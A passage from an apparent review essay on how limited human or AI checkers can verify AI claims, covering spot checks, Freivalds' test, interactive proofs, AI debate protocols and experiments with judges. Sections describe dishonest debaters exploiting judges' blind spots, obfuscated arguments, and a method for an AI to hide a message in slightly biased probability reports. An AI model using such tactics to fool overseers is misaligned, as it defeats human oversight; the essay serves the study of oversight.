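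They also think a licence should cover a particular use rather than a model in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In an experiment they cite, consultants with AI assistance did better on many tasks than those without it. But on one complex management task that was beyond the AI, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution, so results on the other tasks would have been a poor guide to this one.

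Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called "Verification Coverage", which records whether six safeguards are in place for a particular use.

| Safeguard | What an evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | The share of real questions that fall within the approved use |
| Verifier strength | A check on each output, and evidence that checkers stay accurate as the model approaches their own ability |
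| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release |
| Accountability | A named person or organisation responsible for the use |
| Contestability | A way for affected people to get reasons and appeal |
| Revocation | Conditions, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the system |

Each safeguard scores 1 if it is present and adequately documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a use with five of the six safeguards scores 0 and does not get authorisation. An average would give it 83%, which looks good even if the missing safeguard is the only one that would have caught a dangerous fault. Konrad and colleagues allow evaluators to publish a weighted average, but only alongside the six separate scores.

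The rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 62 (9%) had documents containing a prospective study of how the device performs after release. Applied strictly, the rule could block most of the others. The scoring is also less objective than it looks, since somebody has to decide when a safeguard counts as "adequately documented".

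Konrad and colleagues argue against relying on a model's internals partly by citing a clinical study, which found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well its outputs reflected them. They conclude that understanding a model does not mean being able to correct it. This is a fair point about control, but the same result is a reason to look inside a model when deciding whether to believe what it says, because its internal states contained information about hazards that its outputs did not convey. Christiano and colleagues worry about this situation. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is necessary where nothing else gives a reliable signal, and that it may be the most direct way to detect deceptive aims.

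When critics object that some fields have no way to verify outputs, Konrad and colleagues reply that systems in those fields should then not be authorised under the measure. A system could still advise a named person who takes responsibility for the decision, but it could not make important decisions alone. For autonomous use, this accepts one side of the dilemma by giving up whatever correct information the system has to avoid being deceived. For advice, the dilemma passes to the person responsible, who must still decide whether to believe a claim she can't check. The comparison with surgeons doesn't help her much, because hospitals can see whether a surgeon's patients recover, but nobody may ever find out whether the system's advice was right.

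### Claims with no agreed test

Some claims cannot be tested directly but still have good evidence behind them. For example, nobody can observe a star that has moved beyond the edge of the visible universe, yet physicists have good reason to think it still exists, because theories that have passed many other tests imply it. In philosophy, experts often disagree about what would count as evidence.

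In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog discusses a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman for getting answers to philosophical questions from AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for instance, or favour simplicity over fitting every piece of data. The developers would test which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the systems that use that approach and trust the answers.

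This argument relies on a track record and depends on the same assumption of resemblance. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that good reasoning may differ between fields. Science may mostly reward simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions. Two systems could have identical scores on 10,000 forecasts but disagree about whether animal suffering matters. Their scores would give us no reason to prefer either system's ethics, just as the training cases in the vault could not separate the two reporters.

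Bentham's Bulldog answered that if excellent reasoning in every checkable field is not enough, it is hard to see what could assure us that AI has got philosophy right. A reader replied on the website of Forethought, which published the essay, that people extrapolating to philosophy can think about how it differs from the checkable fields and adjust for that. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also test the systems on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. The reader wanted to go further and ask whether the systems' rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and pointed out that somebody still has to decide which answers count as right.

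Logical positivism shows why that last point matters. Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers today plausibly know that it is false, but serious philosophers once believed it. If Ayer and Schlick had written the test in 1936, it might have marked down a system for correctly rejecting the theory.

He also suggests a "ladder" in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This would work only if each generation can recognise better philosophy than it can produce, which another reader doubted. Even then, the process might support several incompatible conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, might reason equally well and never agree. He puts the chance that people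 could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

Success in checkable fields may not carry over to fields where claims cannot be checked. Developers can most easily train systems on tasks with checkable answers, so a system's record on those tasks may overstate its general ability. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, Wei Dai argues that AI abilities are skewed towards short, easily verified tasks even more than human abilities are, and that models are worse at philosophy than people.

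The other is that some philosophical questions may not have answers that are independent of us. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that at least part of good philosophy, particularly in ethics, may be specific to humans. People might care about extending their concepts in a certain way because it is *their* way, not because it is objectively correct. A system's excellence at physics would then be weak evidence that it will extend those concepts as we would want. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if moral truth depends on what we would care about in other circumstances, AI should find it easier to discover, because what we would care about is verifiable. But Carlsmith notes that people may not clearly understand their own method, in which case they may struggle to recognise when a system is following it.

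### A system's reports about itself

Some of a system's claims about itself are easy to test. If a model says that it rarely flatters users, researchers can count how often it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares how models describe themselves with how they behave. The descriptions were very stable, with reliability scores between 0.8 and 0.95 out of 1 when the researchers compared two halves of a model's answers. But a model's description of itself fitted other models about as well as it fitted the model that gave it, so it was a generic first-person account of an AI system.

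Consistency is not a reliable test of truth. A person who reads the same horoscope every morning will describe her character very consistently, even if the horoscope is wrong about her.

*Strangers to Themselves* tests whether models' self-reports are inaccurate because the models withhold information, using questions designed to overcome reluctance or a tendency to give flattering answers. Models did withhold some information, but their self-assessments were still inaccurate under this questioning. The self-assessments did contain some information, but its direction differed between models, so a high self-rating could indicate the trait in one model and its opposite in another. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's behaviour before they can interpret its self-reports, which leaves little need for the reports.

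These results are compatible with the finding that a good model's stated probabilities fit its other responses. A model can be consistent about how likely an event is and still describe its own character inaccurately. Evaluators therefore need separate track records for what a system says about the world and what it says about itself.

Other reports, such as a system's claim that it is or is not conscious, have no agreed measurement to check them against. The nearest evidence is how accurate systems' self-descriptions are when researchers can test them. That record is poor, so it gives little reason to accept the untestable reports, whether the system claims to have experiences or denies it.

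## How a limited checker can verify more than it could work out

Judging a system by its record is mainly a fallback for claims that people cannot check. The number of such claims depends on how much a good method lets a checker verify with limited time and skill. If a person with a free evening can reliably reach the same verdict on a claim as an unlimited auditor, the choice between a feasible and an idealised standard matters much less for that claim.

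Random spot checks do not stretch a checker's time very far. The reviewer described earlier, who checks 5 claims in a report of 40, misses both of its errors about 76% of the time. If the report has 400 claims and still only 2 errors, the figure is about 97.5%. For a report of *n* claims, *f* of them false, the chance that *b* random checks find nothing wrong is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. For the longer report, this comes to (395 × 394) / (400 × 399).

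Bańka and Chudziak build their model of bounded verification on this formula. Their "predictive value of pass" is the probability that a document is free of errors once it has passed. If that probability was *p* before the check, and a faulty document passes with probability *q*, the predictive value is p / (p + (1 − p)q). For a reviewer who starts at 50%, the 57% found earlier for 40 claims falls to 50.6% for 400, so she learns almost nothing from the pass.

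The test of the model used documents assembled from claims with known labels. Each document got 5 checks, and each faulty document contained 2 false claims. When the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of faulty documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%. The overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, while the share of passing documents that had no false claims fell from 82% to 53%. Padding documents with true claims can therefore raise a system's pass rate, as well as make its error rate look better.

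To keep the predictive value at 80% when a faulty document has 2 errors, the reviewer has to check half the claims, which means 5 out of 10, 40 out of 80, or 200 out of 400. Spot checks work better when errors are common. If a fifth of a faulty document's claims are false and she checks five, the predictive value falls only from 82% to 76% as the document grows from 10 claims to 80. So a few random checks can show that a document is generally unreliable, but they are a poor way to find one or two mistakes in an otherwise accurate one.

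A real reviewer could do better than the model by checking the claims that look most doubtful. But she would be relying on her own judgement, and a system that had learned her habits could put its errors in claims she was unlikely to check.

### Checks that use the structure of a claim

Spot checks are weak because an error in one claim usually leaves no trace in the others. But some claims have a structure that lets a checker test all their parts at once. A well-known example is Rusins Freivalds's 1977 test for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Zhang and colleagues use it to illustrate their theory.

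Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Doing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about two billion additions and multiplications. The checker can do this instead:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write down a list, *t*, with a 1 for each head and a 0 for each tail.
2. Multiply B by *t*, which gives another list of 1,000 numbers, and multiply A by that list.
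3. Multiply C by *t*.
4. Reject the claim if the lists from steps 2 and 3 differ.

Multiplying a table by a list takes about two million operations, so one round takes about six million. A correct C always passes, because multiplying by B and then by A has the same effect as multiplying by their product.

To see why a wrong C fails at least half the time, let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. The claim passes only if multiplying D by *t* gives a list of zeros. Suppose the checker has made every coin toss except number *k*. Changing that toss from tails to heads changes number *j* in the list by the value of that nonzero entry, so number *j* can be zero for at most one of the two results. Whatever the other tosses were, the last one therefore has at least a 50% chance of exposing the error.

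For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system gives the last number as 51.

| List *t* | A times (B times *t*) | C times *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

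Each further round with new coin tosses at least halves the chance of missing an error. After ten rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 1,024, and the checker has done about 60 million operations instead of two billion. If one entry in a million were wrong, recalculating ten random entries would find it only once in 100,000 attempts.

As with random checks of a schedule, the system has to commit to its answer before it sees *t*. Otherwise, it could put its errors only in columns where *t* has a 0, and the check would miss them.

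### Putting questions to a more powerful system

In an interactive proof, the checker also questions the system that makes the claim. Suppose an AI system says that two recordings are different, but they sound identical to you. You secretly toss a coin to choose which recording to play, then ask the system which one it heard. If the recordings are different, a system that can hear the difference always answers correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, you can be almost certain that the recordings differ, even though you can't hear the difference.

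Theorists have shown that methods like this let a checker verify a surprising amount, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recount in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). A task needs *polynomial* time or memory if the amount it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a checker with polynomial time can verify any computation that needs only polynomial memory, if she can question a prover with unlimited computing power. Such a computation may take exponential time, which is more than the checker has. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite the solution to a problem so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits of it has a real chance of noticing that it is wrong.

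For mathematically precise claims, a limited checker can often come very close to the verdict of an unlimited one. But many claims depend on human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear or whether a study has a serious flaw. A checker can ask people about these things but cannot write their judgment down as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems fail in general when a computation can consult such a "black box". Some methods with a single prover still work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends efficient interactive proofs to computations that consult human judgment.

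### Allowing for the checker's own mistakes

The verifier in a classical interactive proof is a program that carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Let *q* be the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim fails whenever she makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, which happens with a probability of at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

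1 − c(1 − q)

One round of Freivalds' test has a *q* of 0.5. If the reviewer carries out at least 90% of rounds correctly, a false claim passes each round with a probability of at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Suppose she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. A perfect checker would need five rounds, because 0.5⁵ is about 3.1%. For this reviewer, five rounds leave a chance of up to 0.55⁵, or about 5.03%, so she needs a sixth, which lowers the limit to about 2.8%.

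The first of Zhang and colleagues' two main theorems gives the same answer using a running score. The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/0.55. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20, and rejects it if any check fails. The score is 19.9 after five passes and 36.1 after six, so she accepts after the sixth. Under this rule, the theorem limits her chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most 5%, even if the system adapts its answers to all earlier rounds.

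Their second theorem is the lower bound described earlier on the chance that a true claim is accepted. If the system always answers adequately, the bound for six checks is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. So a review that almost never accepts a false claim might reject nearly half of the true ones.

This 53% is a guaranteed minimum because it assumes that every mistake leads the reviewer to reject a true claim, while the 5% limit assumes that every mistake leads her to pass a false one. If her mistakes always end in a pass, perhaps because she waves checks through when she is tired, she will accept every true claim. If she makes a mistake in exactly 10% of checks and her mistakes always end in a rejection, a false claim passes each check at most 45% of the time. Four rounds would then meet the 5% target, and she would accept about 66% of true claims. Finding out which way people tend to err could therefore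 save a lot of work.

Greater accuracy would help even more. With a *c* of 0.98 instead of 0.9, five rounds are enough, and the reviewer accepts at least 90% of true claims. One way to raise accuracy is to carry out each round three times and take the majority result. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Five rounds would again be enough, and she would accept at least 87% of true claims, but this would take 15 attempts. Repetition doesn't help a reviewer who misreads the same column every time. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a similar result for automated checkers and warns that it does not cover repeated verdicts from a judge whose errors are correlated.

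#### How long a review should be

The limit on false acceptances sets a minimum number of checks, and the requirement to accept true claims sets a maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, *q* is 0.2, the reviewer carries out the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and her accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points with each later check. If she may accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, any fixed number of checks from 2 to 11 is guaranteed to meet both targets.

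For some claims, the theory cannot certify any length. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule of ten conference sessions with 100 requirements, where the organiser repeatedly picks one requirement at random and checks it. If only one requirement is violated, a correct check misses the problem 99% of the time. With a *c* of 0.9 and a 5% target, she would need 332 passed checks, more than three times the number of requirements, and her guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would be practically zero. She would do better to check every requirement once, which would settle the question if she made no mistakes. She is as accurate as the reviewer who needed six rounds of Freivalds' test, but she needs far more checks because a clash between two sessions shows up in only one requirement out of 100, whereas an error in a matrix product shows up in at least half of the possible tests.

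Splitting a review into smaller checks can also help if each one is much easier to get right. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a product of 20-by-20 matrices. A person who does the whole multiplication at once might accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. With five rounds of Freivalds' test, the limit is 3.3%, and the person accepts at least 91% of true claims. These figures depend on assumptions about how mental effort affects accuracy. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it rejects false claims about as well as Freivalds' test and is better at accepting true ones.

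None of this was tested on people, and *c* will be hard to measure because it has to hold for whatever the system says, including accurate answers laid out in a confusing way. People's average success rate with a system that is trying to help is not enough.

### Two systems arguing before a judge

A reviewer who does not know where to look for the weak point in an AI system's claim can ask a second system to find it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two systems, each trying only to win, take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which one gave the most useful true information.

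Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If neither side can improve on the last point, the judge only has to decide whether it is right, rather than compare every beach and flight. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

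Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, can describe what a judge can achieve. A judge that is a polynomial-time program can, working alone, answer only the questions it can solve in that time, a class called P. If one system, Alice, can offer it evidence, the judge can answer any question where a "yes" has a proof it can check quickly, a class called NP. If an opponent, Bob, may reply, the judge can decide whether there is a statement by Alice that survives every possible reply. Each additional turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions the judge can settle. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class that needs only polynomial memory, provided that both sides play perfectly.

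Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to give a figure for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so if hers add up to 78,499, at least one of them is false. Bob names a half where her figure is wrong, and she splits that half again. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge has to test whether it is prime.

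Shamir's theorem also covers PSPACE, with only one prover. Having two helps because debate can still work when the judge has to consult human judgment. The judge may also need to inspect very little. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), any problem that an efficient debate can decide has a debate in which the number of bits the judge inspects grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Increasing the size from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would roughly double that number.

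Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since nobody expects real AI systems to play perfectly. Debate also cannot make up for a lack of access to the facts. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

#### How hard the honest side has to work

Bob can expose Alice's false count only if he knows the correct figure for each half. Counting the primes is easy for numbers below a million, but no known method would let him do it for numbers with 200 digits. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both sides have unlimited computing power. Real systems have limits, so a dishonest one might win because the honest one could not finish its calculations.

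Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debate to avoid this problem. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either of them. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument step by step, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If an AI system drafts a 500-page contract, a person might have to read only a few sentences to settle a dispute over it.

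A more elaborate version allows for people who disagree. In an example from the paper, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must state the probability that a person would see a clear flaw in the study, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

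The number of human judgments these protocols need does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. It depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the raters' opinions. If the answer's probability changes by at most about as much as their opinions do, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to minimise such constants in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings, but the theorem does not guarantee that a handful of raters would be enough.

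The argument must also be one that a very patient person could check in full. In doubly-efficient debate, the person doesn't have to check it all, but Alice still has to write out every step. This rules out conclusions that a system reached through reasoning too long to write down.

#### Flaws that nobody can find

A full argument may be too long to be practical, so debaters would like to break a claim into parts and expand only the part in dispute. But a dishonest system can then split a false claim into many hard parts, so that its opponent knows one of them is false but cannot say which. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

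Suppose a number with 600 digits is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows it is not, but the test does not tell him what the factors are. Alice now divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To find it, Bob would need to work out which range contains the smaller prime, which may be too hard for any computer. If he picks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick one where Alice is right. A judge could run the fast test herself in this case, but with most complicated arguments she would have no such shortcut.

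Obfuscation has arisen in practice as well as in theory, emerging naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's solution, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false part. He only gives a probability that each part is true. Alice must then pick a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

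In the example, Bob could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with one range in 1,000 containing one. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she cannot pick a range where she has a reliable advantage over him. Under the new rules, Alice loses instead of Bob when nobody can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing effort comparable to hers.

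However, Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. If the number were prime, but Alice could defend that claim only by going through the 1,000 ranges, he could still say 99.9% for each. Her argument would be correct, but it would depend on tiny differences in probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. For instance, she might defend a piece of software with 200 tests when 150 sound ones would be enough to convince a reader. Lowering Bob's confidence in each test by one percentage point would hardly affect the conclusion.

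The protocol is sound without the stability assumption, but it needs the assumption to be complete. When every feasible argument for a true claim is delicate, the judge rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where the parts depend on human judgment, since people should be suspicious of an argument that needs many imprecise judgments to be exactly right. Rejecting such claims would be a real loss in mathematics, where long arguments often fail if a single step does.

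The guarantee for Bob also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before he responds. Developers who trained both systems together would have to check that this is roughly what happens. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how that version defined stability. The three newest members of the team found and corrected it.

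### Whose judgment defines the right answer

The theory of debate treats human judgment as an "oracle" that takes a question and returns an answer. The correct verdict on a claim is whatever would follow if people answered every question that the argument raises. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still uses this model. The standard is idealised because it removes the limit on people's time, but it leaves their other limits in place.

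Zhang and colleagues define correctness by the facts, so a reviewer who disagrees with the facts has made a mistake.

The difference matters when many people make the same mistake. Suppose 90% of raters see nothing wrong with a caffeine study that has a subtle statistical flaw. Under the rules of the debate, Alice should say that 10% of people would see a clear flaw, and she should probably include the study. A system that understood the flaw and said 95% would lose. This kind of debate rewards systems for predicting what people would say, as the human simulator did in the diamond example.

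This definition is reasonable for some claims, such as whether a contract is clear, because that depends on how people will read it, and a judge may one day have to decide. It is a poor definition for claims about whether a medicine is safe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that human judgment is fallible in many ways, and asked whether debate could still work if people answered some questions wrongly. A low average error rate would not be enough to make debate safe, because the systems choose which question reaches the judge. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the steps that could appear in an argument. A dishonest system that knows which steps those are can make its false step one of them, and the honest opponent will lose despite correctly pointing to it. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, *c* would be close to 0 for that step, so the limit on the chance of passing a false claim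 would be close to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues' approach avoids this problem, but only if somebody first shows that each check has a known chance of exposing an error and that people can carry it out reliably. They can show the first of these for matrices and schedules, but their guarantees do not cover contested judgments or creative work. Debate covers a much wider range of claims, but it guarantees only agreement with human judgment.

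### When the verdict is right but the transcript steers the judge

Even if a debate always produced the correct verdict, the judge would also form beliefs about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. If a system has several true arguments that it is, and keeps choosing the ones that involve rust and missing bolts, the judge will correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe, but she may also think that somebody neglected its maintenance. The debate was not about maintenance, so the opponent had no reason to challenge that impression.

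Holland and colleagues show that Alice can hide a message in her reports in the version of doubly-efficient debate with disagreeing raters. At each step, Alice reports a probability, and Bob can successfully challenge her only if it is far enough from the truth. She can therefore bias every report slightly, upwards to signal one thing or downwards to signal the opposite. Holland and colleagues prove that below a certain size, the bias hardly affects her chance of winning. The information that the transcript carries about her message grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the bias, until the transcript carries nearly all of the message.

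Similarly, you learn almost nothing from one toss about whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time, but after 10,000 tosses you could guess which with about 98% accuracy.

To go undetected, the bias has to stay below about 0.04 percentage points, given the constants in the published protocol and an answer that is not very sensitive to the raters' opinions. Alice would then need millions of steps to send a clear signal. A person who looks only at one disputed step would not notice the signal, but a program that reads the whole transcript might, and so might another AI system trained on the transcript. A system has much more freedom in ordinary language, because it can choose its examples, their order and what to emphasise.

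As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues would also let Bob challenge Alice when her reports lean in one direction over many steps. Looking at 100 steps together lets him detect a bias about a tenth as large as he could detect in a single step. But the judge has to do more work, and Alice can still use an even smaller bias. She might also switch its direction in a pattern that makes the average look fair.

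Their theorem measures how much a transcript reveals about the hidden message, not how much it changes a judge's mind, and it does not distinguish true impressions from false ones. The bridge's owners may have neglected it, but if they did not, the rules of the debate do not protect the judge from a false impression. Under a standard based only on the verdict, the debate would count as a success either way.

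## Experiments on how well human checks track the truth

The guarantees for debate hold only if human judges are usually right about the one step they are shown. In an early test described by Zhang and colleagues, Saunders and others (2020) showed each judge a single step of a longer argument. Judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Small error rates on single steps add up, as they do when one reviewer makes several checks.

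To test whether passing a human check is good evidence that an answer is right, experimenters need questions with known answers and judges who don't know them. Most experimenters give the judge two answers, exactly one of which is right, so guessing scores 50% on average. When the judge approves or rejects a single answer, the most useful figure is how many wrong answers she approves.

A check that works well on ordinary answers may fail on answers optimised to pass it, so it also matters how the answer was produced. A system may write it without regard to the judge, argue for it after being told to persuade her, or produce it after training on verdicts like hers.

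### Early results on debate and explanations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges difficult questions about science-fiction stories the judges were not allowed to read. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations. In "consultancy", a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage.

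These judges had the skill to understand the story but no access to it. A single quotation can settle a question about a plot, but a quotation from a proof would not help someone who cannot follow the proof. The sample was also small and unusual. The same 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, served as both debaters and judges.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate helped human judges and weaker AI judges, and it worked better when the debaters were more persuasive. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, so part of that advantage probably comes from the debaters finding the right passage.

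*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters randomly chose whether the adviser argued for a right or wrong answer. But debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

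Explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends them to. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims with the help of either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine. The explanations made people more efficient, but people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong.

Judges in the earlier experiments mostly had no strong view beforehand, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. They compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies. Both groups judged claims more accurately after debate, though the benefits were clearest for people with mainstream views. When people in that group stayed wrong, their confidence rose about twice as much after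 consultancy as after debate.

### Whether debate corrects people who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. The judges lacked expertise, but the experimenters hid no text from them. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

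Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy took three turns of at most 100 words. Other participants questioned a single adviser, answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, or discussed the debate in a group afterwards.

| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and answered the same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% |
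| Read a debate and answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the gain in the top row is statistically significant after Carro and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. That group started well below 50% accuracy, and random guessing would have raised it to about 50%. More than half of the 16-point gain could therefore come from making people doubt their mistaken beliefs without conveying the truth.

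The percentages in that row correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people. If everyone had guessed with a 50% chance of being right, at least 53 would have been correct about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues pool this group with the people who read a debate before a discussion. In the combined sample, 61.3% were right after the debate, which would be very unlikely if they were still guessing.

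The advantage over a single adviser is less certain. The two groups differed by about 9 points, and with fewer than 100 people in each, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

People's confidence is a limited guide to which verdicts to trust. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, which is better than average, but only 27.6% of judgments met this threshold.

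Combining judgments helped more than discussing them. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Group discussion barely changed its members' accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. The voting results reuse answers from the other conditions, so they need a new test, but they suggest that a feasible standard may work better if it requires several independent reviewers rather than a committee.

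If these results carried over to a real review, a claim that began with even odds would be roughly 60% likely to be true after one person read a debate and accepted it, which is weak support for an important decision. The results may also not carry over. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The statements were hard to judge because the facts were unfamiliar, not because judging them took long chains of reasoning. Also, nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these judges.

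### What AI judges can and cannot stand in for

Researchers often use a weaker AI model in place of a human judge, mainly because it is cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models, about 150 times as many as from people. Developers also use AI judges to train other models, and experiments with AI judges are directly relevant to that use. But these experiments cannot show how often people make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own simulations.

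An AI judge may also know the answer already. On the questions that Carro and colleagues put to people, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why it helped people but not most of these models.

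They also instructed the judge models to hold a false view of the topic, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because they instructed each judge both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false view may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see the truth.

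Panels of AI judges did not reliably solve the problem. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, when only one judge had the right view, it abandoned that view 25.8% of the time. When only one judge had the wrong view, it corrected itself just 17.7% of the time. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different personas, so the experiment does not show which kind of diversity mattered.

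#### Better labels from a critic

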